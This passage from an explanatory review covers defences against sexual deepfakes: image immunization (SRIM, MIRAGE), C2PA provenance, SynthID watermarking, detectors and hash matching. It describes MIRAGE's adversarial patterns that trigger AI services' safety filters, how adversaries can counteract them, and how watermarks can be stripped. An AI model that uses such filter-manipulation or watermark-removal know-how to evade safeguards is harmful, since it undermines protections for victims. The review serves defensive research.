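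where $D_s$ is the relative shift in the encoder's output after the editor shrinks the photo by $s$. Checking every size at every step would be slow. For a 12-megapixel photo, SRIM uses six sizes and picks one per step, favouring those where the protection is currently worst.

Guo and colleagues tested SRIM on 160 photos with three versions of FLUX.2, a current open-weight editor. They measured how visibly edits of the protected photos differed from edits of the unprotected ones, with 0 meaning no difference. At the least favourable size, SRIM scored between 0.39 and 0.46, which was 2.3 to 2.4 times the score of the best published method, even after they had adapted that method to varying sizes. About 70% of the gain came from pushing the encoder's output away from the original in any direction instead of towards a chosen target. The rest came from focusing on the weakest size.

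SRIM makes real progress on the resizing problem, and does so on much newer editors than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Compression still weakens it, cutting its worst-case score from 0.40 to 0.15 in a smaller test. The only edits tested were turning photos into watercolours and adding snow. Both alter the whole picture, while undressing repaints one part of it, so SRIM could still fail in the way AdvPaint did.

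### Making a service refuse the photo

All of these methods need access to at least part of the editor, such as its encoder, and companies like OpenAI and Google don't publish theirs. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by targeting the safety filter. It adds a pattern to an ordinary photo that makes the filter classify it as sexual content, so the service refuses to edit it, whatever the prompt.

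The method works much like Stable Diffusion's output checker in reverse, since it deliberately moves the photo's vector closer to those of forbidden concepts. The services' own filters are secret, so Nasery and colleagues use eight public networks as stand-ins. For each network $i$, let $\phi_i$ be the average cosine similarity between the protected photo and a few sexual images and phrases. The program then looks for the pattern that maximizes

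$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} \phi_i(x+\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The hope is that a pattern that works on eight different networks will also work on a ninth that nobody outside the company has seen. In June 2026, Nasery and colleagues tested this on 148 images:

| Share of images protected | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 100% | 88.5% | 94% |
| PhotoGuard, better version | 12.8% | 10.8% | 2% |
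| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

No earlier method protected more than 14.2% of the images on any of the three services. MIRAGE's protection also mostly survived when Nasery and colleagues processed a set of 48 pictures of people. Compressing the pictures or halving their width and height made no difference, and 73% to 77% were still protected after a typical social-media crop.

These results depend on a fairly strong pattern, with the same limit of 16 that PhotoGuard used. With a limit of 4, the services refused only 17% to 50% of the photos. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that stronger patterns leave visible marks.

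A determined adversary can also defeat MIRAGE. When Nasery and colleagues used public networks to counteract the pattern, the refusal rate on Gemini and Grok fell to 12.5% according to their text, but their results table gives 10.5% and 6.2%. GPT-Image refused 8.3% of requests. Few people who casually upload a classmate's photo would go to that trouble, but one person could package the method for others to use.

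The test edits were harmless, such as placing a person in an office, so the prompts gave the services no reason to refuse. That makes the high refusal rates more impressive, but it also means that nobody knows how much MIRAGE would add against sexual deepfakes. These services already try to block requests to undress people, so MIRAGE can help only with requests that their other filters miss. The drawback is that owners can no longer use the same services for innocent edits of their own photos.

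A pattern designed to look sexual to many different neural networks could well also trigger the nudity classifiers that social networks may run on uploads. The site might then remove an innocent holiday picture or penalize the account. A false alarm over a photo of a child could have much worse consequences. Nasery and colleagues report no test of this, though one would be easy to run before anyone recommends the method to the public.

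MIRAGE does nothing if the editor has no filter, as when someone runs an open-weight model privately. It would also fail on many free web editors, since the audit of nearly 500 Hugging Face Spaces found no code that checked prompts or uploads. Nasery and colleagues suggest combining MIRAGE with a PhotoGuard-style pattern to cover private editors. They show a few examples where this works but give no success rates. They also assume the photo's owner knows which model the abuser will use. They consider PhotoGuard effective against open-weight editors, but the later undressing test contradicts this.

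### Limits that better patterns do not remove

Even a perfect pattern would protect only the photos that carry it. Most people already have unprotected pictures online, and an abuser needs just one. Friends, schools and employers post more, and anyone with a phone can take a new photo.

An abuser can also save the photo and wait for an editor that the pattern doesn't affect, because the pattern is fixed when the photo is posted. Salman and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee protection against future models.

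People at risk have to protect their own photos before they know whether anyone will target them. Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which 1 in 17 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. At that rate, it would make sense for every teenager to protect every photo, but MIRAGE takes 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to protect a single one-megapixel image.

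Salman and colleagues aim to make AI editing harder for abusers. They don't promise complete protection, and they note that people could fake photos by hand long before diffusion models. Their aim is reasonable, but how much harder the abuse becomes depends on what other tools are available. If a protected photo fails in one editor but works in another free one, the protective pattern has delayed the abuser by only a few minutes.

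They therefore want model developers to support immunization. A developer would offer a tool that protects photos against its own models, and would train each new model to keep failing on photos with the old patterns. Photos would then stay protected against future models from participating developers. The protection would be much less secure against open-weight models, since users could probably remove the trained failure by fine-tuning, as they can with concept erasure. A hosted service willing to cooperate could also get much of the benefit by improving its own filters, which would cover unprotected photos too.

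Under the proposal, a social network could also immunize every upload automatically, after its own resizing and compression, so that individuals would not have to. This would take considerable computation, since SRIM needs 176 seconds per photo on a data-centre GPU, or about 49,000 GPU-hours for a million photos.

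## Marking, detecting and removing images after they are made

Once someone has made a sexual deepfake, the remaining place to stop it is the platform where they try to share it. The platform usually knows nothing about how the file was made, but it can read any provenance record attached to it, look for a watermark in the pixels, run a detector, and compare the image with ones that victims have already reported. Then it has to decide whether to label the image, remove it or leave it alone.

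### Reading the provenance record

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded. Under version 2.3 of C2PA's specification (2026), a program that makes or edits an image builds the record in four steps:

1. It writes a set of assertions, or statements about the image, such as which program made it, what edits followed and whether a generative model was involved.
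2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit, and stores it as a further assertion. The calculation skips the part of the file that will hold the record.
3. It lists all the assertions in a "claim", along with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and embeds the whole record in the file.

To verify the record, the platform checks the signature with the matching public key and checks that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. It then recomputes all the hashes. If someone has edited the picture, the file's hash no longer matches the stored one. If they also replace the stored hash, they change the assertion that contains it, and the assertion no longer matches its own hash in the claim. Updating that hash in the claim invalidates the signature, and only the holder of the private key can make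 a new one.

A valid record is therefore good evidence that the signer's software produced this exact file, but it doesn't prove that the assertions are true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) note in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that whether to believe them depends on how far one trusts the signer.

A missing provenance record shows very little about whether an image is genuine. C2PA's own explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without one. Adding a record is optional, so many genuine photos have none, and someone running an open-weight model privately has no reason to add one. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) notes that distribution on social media can also strip this metadata, so many images have no record by the time a viewer sees them.

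C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and link the image to it with a watermark or fingerprint, either of which can survive the loss of metadata. Young and colleagues modelled 60 combinations of records, watermarks and fingerprints under realistic attacks. Only 20 gave high-confidence results, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. Those 20 required either an intact record that matched the file or a watermark that led to a stored record.

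Platforms could also stop deleting provenance data. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, starting in January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and show it to users.

### Looking for a watermark

A watermark is embedded in the pixels, so removing an image's metadata doesn't remove it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google uses to watermark its AI-generated images. By then the system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

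SynthID consists of two neural networks. The encoder, $f$, takes a finished image and makes faint changes to it. The decoder, $g$, examines any image and scores how likely it is to contain the mark. Google trains the two together. In each round, the encoder marks an image $x$, a program applies a random everyday edit $\tau$, such as cropping or compression, and the decoder has to distinguish the result from an unmarked image with the same edit. Training looks for the pair of networks that makes the fewest errors:

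$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))), +1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)), -1)\big], \qquad d(x, f(x)) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where an answer of +1 means marked and −1 means unmarked, and $d$ measures how visibly the encoder has changed the image. Lowering the limit $\epsilon$ makes the mark harder to see but easier to lose. Protective patterns involve the same compromise.

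The version that Google offers to other companies, SynthID-O, also hides a message of 136 bits, which could identify the model or the customer. Gowal and colleagues tested it on 10,000 photos with 30 kinds of everyday edit. They set the threshold so that the decoder wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images:

| | Edits of random strength | Edits at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Marked images detected, SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% |
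| Marked images detected, best rival | 90.62% | 83.37% |
| Message bits read correctly, SynthID-O | 99.59% | 98.07% |

Detecting the mark is easier than reading the message. At 98.07% accuracy, a 136-bit message contains 2.6 errors on average. Under the harshest combinations of edits, accuracy fell to 89.46%, or about 14 errors. To trace images this way, a service has to store the information redundantly so that it can correct the errors.

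Even a very low false positive rate matters on a large platform. At a rate of 0.1%, a platform that checked 100 million unmarked images would wrongly flag 100,000 of them.

These results come from the developer and cover ordinary edits, not attempts to remove the mark. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the image, and they expect sophisticated attackers to defeat even the best current methods.

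SynthID adds its mark after the generator has finished, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out that step, just as they can leave out Stable Diffusion's output checker. A developer could instead train the model to produce marked images directly, but fine-tuning could probably undo that, as it does concept erasure. Publishing the watermarking networks also makes the mark much easier to remove, as Gowal and colleagues acknowledge.

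From January 2027, California's law bars sites that host generative systems from knowingly offering any whose marks are not "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Young and colleagues consider that standard technically unachievable. The rule might still push sites like Hugging Face to drop models that add no mark, though it can't control what people do with a model after downloading it.

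### Running a detector

If an image has no record and no watermark, the platform can judge it only by its visible content and the fine detail of its pixels. A developer trains a detector on labelled real and AI-made images, and the detector learns whatever differences separate the two.

Some of these differences come from how generators work. *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. Diffusion models leave characteristic patterns in an image's fine detail, which a detector can pick up. DIRE, a detection method, uses a diffusion model to turn an image $x$ into noise and then regenerate it as $R(x)$. The reconstruction error, $|x - R(x)|$, tends to be smaller for AI-made images than for real photos.

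Other differences between real and AI images come only from how the training images were collected. If the real photos show mostly street scenes and the AI images mostly portraits, the detector can score well by recognizing portraits. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by generating each AI image from a description of a real photo and applying the same quality filters to both groups. Their dataset has 1.43 million images and covers 42 generators.

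The main measure is AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Existing detectors averaged 0.871 on the training images, but only 0.716 on selected high-quality images from the hardest generators.

Gushchin and colleagues then applied chains of up to five alterations, such as compression, blurring and colour changes, to imitate what happens to images online. On the hardest processed images, the best existing conventional detector scored only 0.550. Training on the new dataset raised the best score to 0.752, but processing still lowered the retrained detectors' scores. DIRE fell from 0.973 on ordinary test images to 0.779 on processed ones. Much of the drop came from detectors wrongly flagging real photos as AI-made.

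Tests on images circulating online gave similar results. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and Karageorgiou, 2025) tested detectors on real and AI-made images collected from major social networks. Detectors that performed exceptionally well on standard benchmarks struggled with these images. Better design choices raised their average AUC by 26.87%. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) reports accuracy of around 60% for most methods on similar collections and over 80% for two stronger ones.

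None of these figures measures performance on sexual deepfakes. The AI images in REALIS were generated entirely from text prompts, whereas an undressing model repaints part of a real photo and may leave the face and background almost unchanged. Such an image could be harder to classify for a detector that scores the picture as a whole.

### Comparing the image with reported ones

Once a victim has reported an image, the platform can use hash matching to look for further copies without determining whether the image is real or AI-made.

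The cryptographic hash in a C2PA record would be a poor tool for this, since saving the picture again produces a different hash. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the image changes slightly. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others. The result is a string of 64 bits. Two images count as a match if their strings, $h$ and $k$, differ in no more than $T$ places:

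$$\sum_{i=1}^{64} |h_i - k_i| \le T.$$

Compressing a picture might flip two or three bits of its hash, so a threshold $T$ of, say, eight would still find the copy. A heavier alteration can flip more than eight bits, and the system then misses the copy. Raising $T$ catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures.

False matches become more common as the database grows. If an unrelated image has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of matching each stored hash, about 0.1% of unrelated uploads will falsely match a database of one million hashes, and about 1% will falsely match a database of ten million. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review possible matches.

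Victims don't want to send an intimate image to strangers to have it removed. StopNCII.org, a service for adults run by the UK charity SWGfL, computes the hash on the victim's device. Only the hash leaves the device, and participating platforms compare it with the images on their services. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children offers a similar service for images of people who were under 18.

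This protects privacy but makes review harder. A moderator can look at the upload that triggered a match but has no original to compare it with. The service also can't see the picture behind a hash, so someone could register a harmless picture to suppress it, though a moderator would probably notice this when looking at the matched upload.

Hash matching can't find new images. If an abuser generates a second picture from the same photo, it will have a different pose or background, and its hash will probably be very different from the first one's. The victim also has to know that the image exists and have a copy to hash, but many never see what others share in private groups.

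Police databases partly solve this problem for child sexual abuse images, because any such image is illegal. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) explains that a similar database for adults is harder to build because consent isn't visible in the image. A victim's report supplies that information, but only for one image at a time.

Matching also works only on platforms that cooperate. Ding and Suresh count more than 50 websites dedicated to sexual deepfakes, whose operators have little reason to check uploads against a victim's list. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues describe how abuse moved to uncooperative platforms and apps such as Telegram after the UK made sharing these images a crime.

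### Whether to label or remove

A platform that finds an AI-made image often labels it. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues argue that for sexual deepfakes this addresses the wrong problem, and that most research on deepfakes makes the same mistake. Their argument has five steps:

1. Provenance records, watermarks and detectors help people to work out whether an image is synthetic.
2. This protects viewers from deception, such as a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment.
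3. A sexual deepfake harms the person it depicts, even if every viewer knows that it is fake.
4. What makes it abusive is the lack of consent, and an image can be synthetic or authentic with or without consent.
5. Therefore, even a perfect test of authenticity would not tell a platform which images are abusive.

Their four cases illustrate the fourth step:

| | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
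| Synthetic | Artistic nudity that someone makes of themselves with AI | Sexual deepfake |
| Authentic | Consensual pornography | Real intimate image that someone shares without permission |

A platform that removed every synthetic nude and kept every authentic one would get two of the four cases wrong.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, and there is some evidence for it. According to Ding and Suresh, makers of sexual deepfakes often label them as fake, and victims still report psychological harm, damaged reputations and further abuse. Ding and Suresh also cite a study in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional didn't make people consider them less wrong. That study measured public attitudes, so it is only indirect evidence about victims. In 2024, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, considered a label inappropriate because the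 harm came from people sharing and viewing the images, not only from misleading viewers.

To support their claim about research, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues surveyed 39 highly cited papers on deepfakes from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 34 never mentioned non-consensual intimate images, five mentioned them in passing, and none presented a method designed for them. But the search required words such as "detection", "forensics" or "watermark", so it would mostly find tests of authenticity and miss much of the work on concept erasure and immunization. The survey is good evidence that developers of detectors and watermarks had other problems in mind, but weaker evidence about the whole field.

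Labels could also make the harm worse. A platform that prefers labelling to removal might leave the image online and treat an abuser leniently for being open about using AI. If a detector classifies a leaked photo as authentic, the victim can no longer plausibly claim it is fake. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues present these as risks and don't measure how often they occur.

The second risk also shows a limit of their argument. If doubt about a real photo protects the person in it, then what viewers believe affects how much harm an image causes. Proof that a deepfake is fake should therefore help its victim too, at least with an employer or relative who would otherwise believe it. The argument shows that knowing an image is synthetic isn't enough, but it can still help in three ways.

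One use of these tools is to support a victim's claim that an image is fake. A SynthID mark is strong evidence, because the decoder wrongly flagged only 0.1% of unmarked images in Google's test. So is a valid C2PA record from a known AI service. A detector's verdict is much weaker evidence, because detectors often mistake processed photos for AI images. A missing mark does not prove that the image is real, and images made with open-weight models usually have no mark.

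Marks can also help to trace an image to its source. A C2PA record can identify the software that signed it, and a watermark's message can identify a model or customer. Neither necessarily identifies the person responsible, so an investigator would still need the service's logs. The evidence that this would work comes from technical tests of how well the message survives editing. Sometimes the model can be identified without a watermark, as when people used Grok to digitally undress women in the comments on X.

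The third use is removal, for which Qiwei, Santo and colleagues recommend that platforms use detection as an internal flag, with no public label. If an image appears to be a sexual deepfake of a real person, the platform would hide it or send it for urgent review. The flag can't establish consent, and the platform doesn't have the photo uploaded to the generator, which the generator's operator could use for a face match, so a moderator would sometimes hide consensual images. The researchers accept these mistakes because a platform can restore a wrongly hidden image but can't undo the harm from a deepfake that people have already seen and saved. They don't test such a system, so its error rates are unknown.

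A report from the person depicted is better grounds for removal than any of these signals because it directly addresses consent, but it makes the victim do the work. Ding and Suresh point out that many victims are unwilling to report the abuse or lack the energy and money for a long takedown process, and that removing one image doesn't prevent the next. Internal flags could spare victims some of that work by finding images that nobody has reported yet.
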